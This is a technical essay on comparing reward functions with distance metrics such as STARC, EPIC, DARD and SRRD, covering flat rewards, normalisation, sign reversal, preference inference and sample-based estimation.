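### How far a flat reward is from other rewards

When a reward's canonical form is zero, STARC metrics leave it at zero instead of dividing by its norm. With L2 and five actions, the normalised non-flat rewards form a sphere, and every flat reward is at its centre. If the divisor and the distance use the same norm, a flat reward is at distance 0 from other flat rewards and distance 1 from every non-flat reward. The largest distance is 2, between a non-flat reward and its negative. Skalse and Abate halve the L2 distance, so flat rewards are 0.5 from every non-flat reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

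When the normalising norm differs from the distance norm, a flat reward's distance from another reward depends on what that other reward is. After division by the L2 norm, a flat reward has an L1 distance of 1.79 from A, 1.41 from B and 2 from C. The variation comes entirely from A, B and C, and the flat reward gives no information about any of them.

Two arguments support a distance of 1 between a flat reward and a non-flat one. Optimising a flat reward permits any change of policy, including a change from the best policy under the true reward to the worst. Skalse and colleagues note that the largest loss is then the whole value range, so worst-case regret is 1. If the value range is used both to normalise rewards and to measure the distance between them, worst-case regret can never exceed the distance, and here the two are equal. Also, a normalised reward and its reverse are 2 apart, so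 by the triangle inequality a flat reward equally far from both must be at least 1 from each.

On the other hand, the reverse of A has the same worst-case regret of 1 as a flat reward but is twice as far from A. The larger distance is reasonable if we care about typical outcomes as well as the worst. An agent trained on the reverse of A loses everything it could lose. With a flat reward, the agent's behaviour depends on its starting point or tie-breaking rule, and it loses 80% if it chooses at random.

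Less defensibly, the L2 distance puts a flat reward closer to A than any reward at an angle of more than 60 degrees to A. The flat reward is at distance 1, while an unrelated, perpendicular reward is at √2, or about 1.41. Some useful rewards are also farther away than the flat one. Under (11, 10, 10, 0, 0), the best action is the same as under A and worst-case regret is 0.91, yet this reward is 1.03 from A. A search for the learned reward with the smallest L2 distance would therefore select a flat reward over this one, although a flat reward gives the agent nothing to learn from.

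Measuring the distance by angle avoids this problem. The zero reward has no direction, so Skalse and colleagues need a separate rule for it. They put it at 90 degrees from every other reward, which makes a flat reward as far away as an unrelated one.

EPIC has no such rule. The Pearson correlation divides by both standard deviations, so it is undefined if either canonical reward is constant. Setting the correlation to zero would give a Pearson distance of √(1/2), or 0.71, the same as the distance to an unrelated reward. But this would also place a constant canonical reward 0.71 from itself, so a program would need another rule for comparing two of them. The Python libraries NumPy and SciPy return "not a number" for the correlation of a constant list, so anyone who computes EPIC with them has to check for this case.

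The regret calculation can run into 0/0 as well, because it divides the loss by the value range. Under a flat reward every policy has the same value, so both are zero. In their experiment, Skalse and colleagues replace a zero range with 1, which makes the regret 0. Since they average the regret in both directions, the result can't exceed 0.5 if one of the rewards is flat, even though worst-case regret is 1 when the flat reward is the learned one.

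### A jump that no convention can remove

Mapping the zero reward to a different point wouldn't make normalisation continuous. Let s be any normalisation that ignores scale, so that s(kR) = s(R) for every k > 0. As k shrinks to 0, kR approaches the zero reward, so if s were continuous there, s(R) would equal s(0) for every R, and all rewards would normalise to the same point.

A continuous normalisation that ignored scale would therefore make all rewards identical. Skalse and Abate prove a corresponding result for models of behaviour. If a continuous rule turns rewards into policies, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the policy, then the rule produces the same policy for every reward. They note that a rule could avoid this by depending on scale only near the zero reward, but find this "somewhat unnatural".

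A sound distance, meaning one that bounds worst-case regret from above, also cannot be continuous. For every k > 0, kR and −kR rank policies in opposite orders, so their worst-case regret is 1, and a sound distance must keep them at least some fixed distance apart however small k becomes. But both approach the zero reward as k shrinks, so a continuous distance between them would have to approach zero.

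The jump can appear in the experiment by Skalse and colleagues, which moves from one reward to another in 16 steps. If the second reward is flat, the first 15 steps only shrink the part of the first reward that matters, so the STARC distance stays at 0. It jumps to 1 at the last step.

### Noise at full size

Exactly flat rewards are less of a practical problem than nearly flat ones. Suppose the true reward is 5 for every action and a learned reward has two small errors:

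(5.01, 5, 4.99, 5, 5)

Its mean is 5, so the centred version is (0.01, 0, −0.01, 0, 0), with an L2 norm of about 0.014. After division it becomes

(0.707, 0, −0.707, 0, 0)

The errors were 0.2% of the original rewards, but after normalisation they make up the entire reward, which has length 1. Its L2 distance from A is 0.647, exactly the same as B's. Swapping the two errors raises this distance to 1.89. Without errors, it would be 1.

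With more states and actions, the result varies less but is no more informative. For 32 states and 4 actions, canonical rewards form a 96-dimensional space, in which a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given reward. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to a flat reward therefore typically raises its distance from the true reward from 1 to about 1.41.

In one sense this is correct, because an agent trained to perfection on the noisy reward takes action one every time, since 5.01 is more than 5. Neither the ranking of policies nor worst-case regret depends on how large the differences are. But the normalised reward is misleading when training can't detect such small differences, or when we don't trust the learned numbers to two decimal places.

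Normalising the noisy reward also matters for agents whose behaviour depends on scale. An agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(R) takes action one 20.2% of the time under the noisy reward, which is close to choosing at random, and 36.7% of the time under the normalised version.

A result by Skalse and Abate shows how precise a reward has to be before its normalised form is reliable. To guarantee that an error moves a reward by at most ε in their standard STARC metric, for ε below 0.5, the L2 norm of the error can be no more than

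L2(c(R)) · sin(2 arcsin ε)

For small ε, this is about 2ε times the size of the canonical reward. With ε = 0.1, the largest tolerable error has length 0.89 for A but only 0.0028 for the noisy reward. An error at least as large as the canonical reward can cancel or reverse it.

Rounding can cause the same problem when a reward is exactly flat. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 three times and dividing by 3 gives 0.10000000000000002. Centring (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) then leaves about −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ in each entry, so the computed L2 norm isn't zero and the rule for a norm of zero doesn't apply. Dividing by that norm gives (−0.577, −0.577, −0.577).

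Nearly flat rewards probably also affected the experiment on random environments. About 8% of the random rewards were sparse and were zero on every transition that was possible in practice, so all policies had nearly the same value under them. Simulated episodes would almost never include a transition with nonzero reward, so without shaping the estimated value range and the regret would both be zero. The canonical reward, however, was tiny but not exactly zero, so normalising scaled it up to full size. These rewards therefore counted as flat in the regret but not in the distance.

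### Thresholds, small constants and reported sizes

One remedy is to treat a reward as zero if its canonical size is below a threshold. Another is to replace the divisor by the threshold whenever the divisor is smaller. A third is to add a small constant to every divisor. The table applies all three to the L2 norm, using 0.1 as the threshold and as the constant, and shows the length of each reward after normalisation:

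| Reward | Canonical size | Plain division | Zero below 0.1 | Divide by at least 0.1 | Add 0.1 to the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.978 |
| 0.001A | 0.0045 | 1 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| (5.01, 5, 4.99, 5, 5) | 0.014 | 1 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.124 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three remedies suppress the noise, but they also suppress 0.001A, which is just A in a unit a thousand times as large. Two of them leave 0.001A with less than half the length of the noise. We can't tell from the size of a canonical reward whether the reward has a small signal or merely a large unit.

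Setting small rewards to zero also moves the discontinuity from zero to the threshold. A reward of size 0.0999 gets a length of 0, while one of size 0.1001 gets a length of 1. The other two methods lose the regret guarantee because they are continuous. They place 0.001A and −0.001A less than 0.1 apart, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. They also place A and 0.001A more than 0.9 apart, even though both rank policies identically.

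Adding a constant also changes every comparison slightly. In the table, the distance between A and 2A would rise from zero to about 0.011. A constant such as 10⁻⁸, which is common in machine-learning code, has a negligible effect on ordinary rewards. It prevents division by zero but is too small to help with errors of 0.01.

A cutoff on canonical size as a fraction of raw size can separate small rewards from noise, but it can also discard a real reward, because shaping changes the raw size. The noisy reward has a raw L2 norm of 11.18, and its canonical size is 0.13% of that. The fraction is 89% for both A and 0.001A, so a 1% cutoff would keep them and discard the noise. But if we add 1,000 to every entry of A, the fraction falls to 0.2%, and the same cutoff would discard A. A much lower cutoff, such as one part in 10¹², is still useful for catching rounding errors, because they grow with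 the raw numbers.

The remaining option is to divide as usual and report the canonical size beside the normalised reward. This keeps the regret guarantee and lets the reader compare the size with the expected error. If measurements are accurate to about 0.01, a canonical size of 0.014 is a clear warning, while 4.47 is not. However, a program that ranks thousands of rewards needs a single number, and this option gives no rule for weighing distance against size. Readers also need to know the unit and the typical error to interpret the reported size.

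For exact comparisons, I would use plain division with a cutoff just above rounding error. For learned rewards, I would also report the size, and raise the cutoff only if it can be based on an estimate of the error.

### Rewards that are flat in only one environment

In a task that never ends, a constant reward is flat for any transition function and discount factor. Whether other rewards are flat depends on one or both. For example, the two-state reward built from potentials of 0 and 100 is flat with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.95 and the same rewards, an agent that starts in the first state and stays there earns 0, while one that moves to the second state and stays there earns 90 − 190 = −100. The width of the value range has therefore grown from 0 to 100.

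Whether a reward is flat also depends on the transition function. A reward that is nonzero only on impossible transitions is flat, but it may not be flat in a new environment where those transitions are possible.

Skalse and Abate show that this is a serious problem for a program that infers a reward in one environment for use in another. Suppose that S′-redistribution has no effect on the program's data, as when the data come from an optimal agent. If the transition function then changes at all, some rewards that fit the data equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as the metric allows. To see why, let F be a reward that is flat in the old environment but not in the new one. Then R + kF and R − kF rank policies identically in the old environment for every k. In the new one, F dominates both rewards when k is large, so they rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

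A distance that doesn't depend on the environment can't identify rewards that are flat only because of which transitions are possible. DARD uses the transition function but can also fail. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the opposite. Both rewards are flat, but the DARD distance between them is positive because its last term can pair states that never follow one another.

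### Why EPIC is not sound

In the DARD example, irrelevant numbers make two equivalent rewards look different. They can also make two opposed rewards look alike, which is how Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound.

Choose two of EPIC's canonical rewards, r and x, that are perpendicular and have an L2 norm of 1. Let r affect the choice of policy, and let x be a pure S′-redistribution, so that it has no effect on any policy's value. Now compare

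0.1r + x and −0.1r + x

Since x makes no difference to policy values, the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The best policy under one is the worst under the other, so worst-case regret is 1. EPIC's canonicalisation removes shaping but not x. Each reward therefore has an L2 norm of √(0.1² + 1²), or 1.005, while their difference, 0.2r, has a norm of 0.2. Dividing each reward by its norm leaves them 0.2/1.005 = 0.199 apart, out of a maximum of 2. The EPIC distance is half of this, about 0.1.

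Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 reduces the L2 distance to 0.02, and smaller values bring it as close to zero as we like, while worst-case regret stays at 1. So no constant multiple of the distance can bound the regret.

The five-action process with a sixth transition that never occurs gives a rough picture of such a pair. With shaping removed but redistribution left in, take

(4, −1, −1, −1, −1, 44.7) and (−4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 44.7)

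The first five entries are the centred A and its reverse. The sixth entry makes up nearly all of both norms, so after division the two lists are again only 0.199 apart. A threshold on the L2 norm wouldn't help, because both norms are about 45 even though the rewards are small for the purpose of choosing a policy.

Switching to another norm doesn't help either. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for every distance that removes only shaping, divides by a norm and then measures what is left. Dividing by the value range would keep 0.1r + x and −0.1r + x apart, because the value range ignores x. But x could then grow without limit after division, so 0.01r + x and 0.01r − x would be very far apart even though they rank policies identically. A STARC metric removes x before it divides, so 0.1r + x and −0.1r + x reduce to a reward and its negative. These are at the maximum distance of 2 when the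 divisor and the distance use the same norm.

The proof needs two rewards that share a large irrelevant part. This could easily happen if two designers both include a penalty of 1,000 for a crash that can't occur in the environment. The penalty would dominate both norms and hide any disagreement about the actions that the agent can take. A coverage distribution that gives little weight to impossible transitions reduces the problem, but EPIC's independence from the environment depends on including those transitions.

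## Keeping a reward apart from its reverse

R and −R have the same norm, so dividing each by its norm puts them at opposite points on the surface of the unit ball. The distance between them is 2 when measured in that same norm, and 1 on EPIC's scale.

The division must remove only positive factors, because multiplying a reward by a negative number reverses its ranking of policies. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two rewards equivalent only if, apart from shaping, one is a positive multiple of the other. If a distance ignored negative factors too, the distance between A and −A would be 0. The worst-case regret between them is 1, so no multiple of that distance could bound regret.

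Reversing both rewards doesn't change the distance between them, since −A is as far from −B as A is from B under any norm. People who write tasks as costs to minimise can therefore compare two costs in the same way as two rewards, but they have to change the sign of one before comparing a cost with a reward.

Reversing only one of two rewards changes the L2 distance between them from d to √(4 − d²). B is 0.647 from A, so −B is 1.89 from A. A reward perpendicular to A is 1.41 from A and stays at that distance when reversed.

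### What a distance of 2 means

Under L2, only the reverse of a reward is at distance 2 from it, because the two have to point in exactly opposite directions.

L1 and L∞ reach 2 more easily. The L1 distance is 2 minus twice the overlap, so it is 2 whenever no action has the same sign in both rewards. The L∞ distance is 2 whenever a single action has the value 1 in one normalised reward and −1 in the other. Two pairs of rewards over four actions show the difference:

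| Pair | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |

Neither pair consists of a reward and its reverse. The rewards in the first pair are nonzero on different actions, and those in the second agree on half their entries. Under L2, both pairs count as unrelated, which fits how the rewards rank actions. The rewards in the first pair agree on the order of two pairs of actions and disagree on two. Those in the second agree on one and disagree on one. For every other pair of actions, at least one of the rewards gives both actions the same value.

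The same thing happens in the five-action example. These are the distances from A:

| Reward | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Value range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −B | 2 | 1.89 | 2 | 2 |
| −C | 1.67 | 1.87 | 2 | 2 |

A distance of 2 is a fair warning about worst-case regret in all these cases, because that regret is 1 for every pair in both tables. But the distance doesn't show whether a reward is reversed, and this matters because changing the sign repairs a reversed reward completely but does nothing for the four-action pairs. For example, changing the sign of (0, 0, 1, −1) gives (0, 0, −1, 1), which is also at L1 distance 2 from (1, −1, 0, 0).

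If the divisor and the distance use different norms, the distance between a reward and its reverse depends on the reward. After division by the L1 norm, the L2 distance to the reverse is 1.12 for A, 1.41 for B and 1.00 for C, so no single value indicates a reversal.

The estimated distance between a reward and its reverse can also differ from 2. Skalse and colleagues used L2 to compare several rewards for a simulated robot arm with the true one. The estimated distance was 1.71 instead of 2 for the reversed reward, and 0.90 instead of 0 for a shaped copy of the true reward. They suggest that the estimates are too large because the method sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain why the distance to the reversed reward was too small. Independent noise in the two estimated rewards would explain both errors, because it pulls the correlation towards zero and the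 L2 distance towards 1.41. The sign of the correlation is therefore a safer test for a reversal than a distance of exactly 2.

### Dividing by a number that can be negative

People sometimes fix the scale by setting one chosen reward to 1, or by making the average reward 1. Both methods divide by a number that changes sign with the reward, so the two minus signs cancel:

| Divisor | A becomes | −A becomes |
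|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | (0.894, −0.224, −0.224, −0.224, −0.224) | (−0.894, 0.224, 0.224, 0.224, 0.224) |
| Entry for action one | (1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | (1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
| Entry for action two | (−4, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (−4, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Mean of the raw reward | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Dividing by the entry for action two merges A with −A, and it can also change the correlation between two rewards. That entry is −1 in the centred A, −4 in B and 1 in C, so the division reverses A and B but not C. The correlation between A and B stays at 0.791, while the correlation between A and C changes from 0.745 to −0.745. Dividing by the entry's absolute value would keep the sign, but it fails when the chosen entry is zero, as the entry for action three is in B.

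Another problem with the mean is that dividing by it can reverse a reward. The mean of a centred reward is always zero, so it can only be used to divide raw rewards, whose mean changes with any constant added to them. Subtracting 2 from every entry of A gives (3, −2, −2, −2, −2), which ranks policies as A does but has a mean of −1. Dividing by that mean gives (−3, 2, 2, 2, 2), which makes action one the worst.

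Restricting rewards to non-negative numbers avoids the sign problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, and also require the rewards to sum to 1. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). −A becomes (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), after 5 is added to every entry to remove the negative values. The two stay distinct, but the range of values is four times as large for A as for −A.

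### Absolute and squared correlation

A squared correlation measures how well a straight line fits some data, whether the line slopes up or down, so it gives a learned reward and its reverse the same score. The correlation of A with −A is −1, and its square is 1, which looks like a perfect match. −B also appears closer to A than C does, with a squared correlation of 0.625 against 0.556. Taking the absolute value of the correlation has the same effect.

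Treating a reward and its reverse as the same is a mistake that is harder to spot when a program chooses the scale by least squares, finding the factor k that brings kR as close as possible to the true reward A. If R is −A, the best factor is k = −1 and the error is zero. Requiring k to be at least zero fixes this, because the best factor for −A is then 0 and the error is as large as A itself.

### When a reward and its reverse have different sizes

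Dividing by the gap between the best policy and a random one keeps the sign, but the gap is 4 for A and 1 for −A. The gap is smaller for −A because four of the five actions are tied for best, so a random policy is close to the best one. After division, A becomes (1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) and −A becomes (−4, 1, 1, 1, 1).

If one person has reward A and another has −A, their rewards cancel when normalised by any norm and added. With best minus random, the sum is (−3, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), so the person who wants to avoid action one gets exactly what they want.

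It also affects comparisons, because writing every reward as a cost can now change which of two rewards is closer to a third. Rewards B and C are at L2 distances of 0.87 and 1.00 from A. With all three signs changed, the distances are 3.46 and 3.27, so C is now closer than B.

Adding the sizes of a reward and its reverse removes the asymmetry. The first size is the best value minus the random value, and the second is the random value minus the worst, so they add up to the value range. For A, B and C, the sums are 4 + 1 = 5, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 3 = 7.

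### Behaviour that fits both signs

A good divisor preserves a reward's sign but cannot determine it. When a program infers a reward from behaviour, the data may not determine the sign either.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a person's behaviour with a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy. Every planner p has a negative, which treats each reward as p would treat its reverse:

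(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If we give the negative planner the reward −R, the minus signs cancel and it produces p(R), the original behaviour. For example, someone who always takes action one may have reward A and choose the action with the highest reward, or have reward −A and choose the action with the lowest.

Observing a person in more situations doesn't show whether they maximise B or minimise −B. If action one becomes unavailable, both kinds of person take action three, four or five. The sign therefore differs from the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as ill-posed because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an unknown positive factor is harmless and that observing optimal agents in enough environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity.

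A program that doesn't know whether the reward is A or −A can minimise its worst loss only by taking the first action half the time. It then loses half the value range whichever reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the more general theorem that, if any reward is possible, every policy has some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates both the planner p and the reward R. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two negations, so the shortest programs for the two pairs have almost the same length in any reasonable programming language.

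A reward and its exact opposite can explain the same action, even if we rule out planners that deliberately pick the worst action as too perverse. In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes about his hand.

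Examining Alice's brain might help us tell the two versions of her apart. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob's behaviour and her chance of winning.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The same reasoning seems to undermine the use of simplicity in physics. We could put two cancelling minus signs into any theory without changing its predictions, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, answers that a doubly negated version of general relativity would do no harm because it would predict just as well. Preferences are different because we want to use the reward for more than prediction, and a program that maximises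 A does the opposite of one that maximises −A.

Another reply is that (−p, −R) is slightly longer than (p, R), so a strict search for the shortest program would find the right sign. This relies on a difference of a few symbols, and either pair can be the shorter one. A planner that minimises a function is as simple as one that maximises it, and "minimise −A" accurately describes someone who always takes action one. The description becomes dangerous when another program extracts −A from it and maximises −A.

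Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that simplicity favours explanations that are wrong in other ways. One such explanation pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and copies the person's behaviour. They conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than this. This is the weaker part of the paper, because human preferences may be very complex and still be part of the shortest program that generates human behaviour, if that is how the behaviour actually arises. The result about the sign doesn't depend on this conjecture, because an explanation and its reverse are about equally complex.

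### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People constantly judge each other's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational. They call these assumptions normative because behaviour alone can't establish them. Fixing a reward's sign requires only the weak normative assumption that people tend to do what is better by their own standards.

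In the most common version, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βR), or to exp(βQ) when actions have later consequences, where Q is the long-run value of an action. The sign assumption is that β is positive. Changing the signs of both β and R leaves every probability the same. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to set β, and suggests inferring it from the demonstrations instead. A program that infers β has to restrict it to positive numbers, or two opposite rewards will fit the demonstrations equally well.

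Kim and colleagues require an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value, and keep every reward consistent with those limits. They don't model how people make mistakes. Whether this method can tell a reward from its reverse depends on how good the demonstrators are and on the scale. Suppose someone takes action one with probability q. With non-negative rewards that sum to 1, their average shortfall per step is 1 − q under A and q/4 under −A. A limit can admit A and exclude −A only if 1 − q is less than q/4, so q must be above 80%. If we divided by the value range instead, the shortfalls would be 1 − q and q, so q would only need to be above 50%.

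Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what happens without such an assumption. They used 8,000 demonstrations in small grid mazes to train a neural network to act as the planner while also inferring the rewards. The 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator included optimal, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random errors. In one version, they built in the assumption that demonstrators are close to rational by first training the network to imitate an optimal agent. In another, they first trained it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards.

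| What fixes the sign | Share of maximum reward earned (all demonstrators) | Actions predicted correctly (optimal demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Near-rational start | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Nothing | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The first column of results shows how much true reward an agent earns by planning with the inferred reward. The second shows how well the network predicts the demonstrator's actions after the walls of the maze have moved. When nothing fixes the sign of the reward, the network predicts actions best but infers a nearly useless reward, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the inferred reward is right.

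The network probably fitted the behaviour through the planner and left almost no information in the reward. A flipped sign is less likely, because a reversed reward would send the agent to the worst squares and should give a strongly negative score, and the differences between runs look too small for a mixture of correct and reversed rewards. The near-rational start prevents both failures, even though most of the demonstrators were biased or made random errors.

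### Checking the sign

An easy test of the normalisation code is to run R, 100R and −R through it, where R is any reward that isn't flat. The first two results should be identical, and the third should be their exact negative. Signed divisors and best minus random both fail this test. The distance needs a separate test, because a squared correlation can lose the sign even after correct normalisation. If normalisation and distance use the same norm, R and −R should be 2 apart, or 1 apart for EPIC.

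The simplest way to check that a learned reward isn't reversed is to compare a few pairs of behaviours whose order is known, such as reaching the goal and crashing on the way. If A is the true reward, action one is better than each of the other four. A, B and C rank all four pairs correctly, while −A, −B and −C rank them all incorrectly. It is best to compare the total value of whole behaviours, because shaping can reorder individual rewards.

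More comparisons help to distinguish a reversed reward from an unrelated one. An unrelated reward gets about half of them right, and has roughly a one in a thousand chance of getting ten independent ones all wrong. The comparisons should also come from different parts of the task, because an inferred reward can have the wrong sign in only some states. Such a reward can still fit the behaviour perfectly, since the planner could be rational in some states and perverse in others.

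If a reward fails every comparison, the cause may be a simple mistake, such as using a cost as a reward or swapping the preferred and rejected options in the training data. Changing the sign then solves the problem, but a reward that fails about half of the comparisons will still fail about half after the change.

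## Estimating the scale from samples and for learned reward models

A program can list every reward and calculate a norm exactly when there are five actions, or even the 4,096 transitions of the random environments. But a robot arm has infinitely many transitions, and a language model has more possible responses than anyone could score, so we have to estimate both the divisor and the distance from a sample.

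### Turning sums into averages

Skalse and colleagues start from a simple identity. If v is a list of N numbers and i is a random position in it, with all positions equally likely, then

Lp(v) = N^(1/p) · (E[|vᵢ|^p])^(1/p)

So the L1 norm is N times the average absolute value, and the L2 norm is √N times the root mean square. Dividing a reward by its norm puts N^(1/p) in the denominator of every entry, and measuring the distance in the same norm multiplies the result by N^(1/p) again. The factors cancel, and we never need to know N. This leaves a short procedure:

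1. Draw a sample of transitions and compute both canonical rewards on each of them.
2. Divide each reward by its average absolute value in the sample (for L1) or by its root mean square (for L2).
3. Take the average absolute difference between the two results (for L1) or the root mean square difference (for L2).

A and B in the five-action example each have an average absolute value of 1.6. Dividing by it gives (2.5, −0.625, −0.625, −0.625, −0.625) and (2.5, −2.5, 0, 0, 0), which differ by 0.75 on average. The full L1 calculation gave the same number.

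In a continuous environment, the same averages are computed with integrals instead of sums. Skalse and colleagues draw a state and an action at random and take the next state from the simulator, so the sample contains no impossible transitions. VAL also requires the expected future reward of some fixed policy, which a neural network can learn from simulated experience. This takes less work than training an agent because the policy doesn't have to improve.

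The divisor and the distance must use the same distribution over transitions. Suppose we estimate A's L1 divisor with all five actions equally likely, but measure distances on data from a policy that takes action one 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly. The distance between A and −A is then 4.63 instead of 2. If the policy never takes action one, the distance is 1.25.

It is also best to use the same transitions for both rewards. With 1,000 sampled transitions and Gaussian rewards, the L1 and L2 divisors are typically off by about 2%. If R and 100R share a sample, their divisors have the same percentage error, so their distance is still exactly zero. With separate samples, A's divisor might be 1.57 in one and 1.63 in the other, which would put A about 0.04 from itself.

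### Why the largest value resists sampling

The largest absolute value is not an average, so the identity doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues take the largest value in the sample. They considered searching for the maximum with an optimisation algorithm, but that required an assumption about the reward's shape that they didn't want to make.

Take again a canonical reward with 4,096 entries, of which one has size 100 and all the others have size 1. A sample of 1,000 transitions misses the spike with probability (1 − 1/4096)^1000, or 78%. Written as averages, the three sizes are:

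| Norm | True size | Estimate if the sample misses the spike (78%) | Estimate if it contains the spike once (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.10 |
| L2 | 1.86 | 1 | 3.32 |
| L∞ | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The L1 estimate is within 8% of the truth in both cases. The L∞ estimate is usually 99% too low. The L2 estimate is also unreliable, at 46% too low without the spike and 79% too high with it. We would need about 12,300 draws, three times the number of transitions, to have a 95% chance of sampling the spike.

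Even without a spike, the largest value in a sample grows with sample size. For Gaussian rewards, it is typically about 3.4 standard deviations in a sample of 1,000 and 4.0 in a sample of 10,000. L∞ divisors are therefore comparable only if they come from samples of the same size.

Sparse goal rewards make the scale hard to estimate from samples, whichever norm is used. If only one of the 4,096 entries is nonzero, 78% of samples of 1,000 contain only zeros, and the reward looks flat. VAL reduces this problem because it gives a nonzero reward to any action that changes the probability of reaching the goal, not only to the last step. Another remedy is to sample transitions near the goal more often and give each of them less weight in the averages.

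### The Reacher experiment

Skalse and colleagues used this procedure on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Eleven numbers describe the state and two describe the action. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. They used VAL with a random policy, L2 for both the divisor and the distance, and a discount factor of 0.99.

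They compared the true reward with four others: a shaped copy, a version that also rewards closeness to a second, less important target, a random linear function of the state and action variables, and the reverse. For L2, a distance d corresponds to a correlation of 1 − d²/2 when the canonical rewards have mean zero, so the table gives both:

| Reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance | Implied correlation |
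|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.897 | 0.60 |
| Second target | Fairly small | 1.257 | 0.21 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.378 | 0.05 |
| Reverse | 2 | 1.706 | −0.46 |

The order is right, but the distances are far off, probably because of independent noise in the estimated rewards.

A simple model shows how much noise it would take. Suppose each estimated canonical reward is the correct one plus independent noise, and the noise has q times the variance of the correct reward. The correlation between the true reward and its shaped copy then falls from 1 to 1/(1 + q), and the distance between them rises from zero to

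√(2 − 2/(1 + q))

This equals 0.897 when q is about two thirds. The same noise would leave a random reward at about 1.41 and lower the reverse from 2 to 1.79. The actual estimate for the reverse was 1.706, which would require a q of about 1.2, so the amount of noise probably differed between rewards.

The learned value function is a likely source of so much noise, although Skalse and colleagues don't say so. VAL adds −V(s) + γV(s′) to each reward. Reacher's reward is never positive, so rewards from different steps don't cancel out, and with a discount factor of 0.99, V can be 100 times as large as the reward for one step. The two value terms nearly cancel, but the network's errors in them may not. A 1% error in V can be as large as the reward.

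Skalse and colleagues consider the inflated distances harmless for ranking rewards, which is fair for rewards as different as these four, but noise makes good candidates hard to tell apart. With q at two thirds, two learned rewards with true distances of 0.1 and 0.3 would have estimated distances of about 0.90 and 0.92, and a small sampling error could reverse their order. Anyone who estimates distances this way should include a shaped copy and the reverse as controls, and train a separate value network for each. The shaped copy's distance shows how much of every other distance may be noise.

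### When most transitions are missing

EPIC and DARD avoid value networks by averaging rewards over sampled transitions, but this causes a different error. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate it with eight states and one action. EPIC's sampling formula canonicalises a reward by adding up the rewards for moving from a state to each of the eight states and dividing by eight. If the data contain only three of those moves, the formula still divides by eight, so the shaping terms no longer cancel.

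In their example, the reward is 1 everywhere, plus shaping from potentials with magnitudes up to 20, so the canonical reward should be zero. They computed it for a single transition across 1,000 simulations. The standard deviation of the results was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. Dividing by the scale would enlarge this leftover shaping to full size even though the underlying reward is flat, as it does with noise in nearly flat rewards.

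More data doesn't always help. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 different moves. When Nyanhongo and colleagues restricted movement this way on larger grids, coverage stayed below 10% however many episodes they ran, and EPIC did little better than a correlation of the raw rewards.

Their distance for such data, SRRD, adds four more averages to the canonicalisation. They prove upper limits on the leftover shaping, relative to the size of the reward, of M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. These limits are less impressive than they look because the definition of relative error divides by the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which alone accounts for a factor of two.

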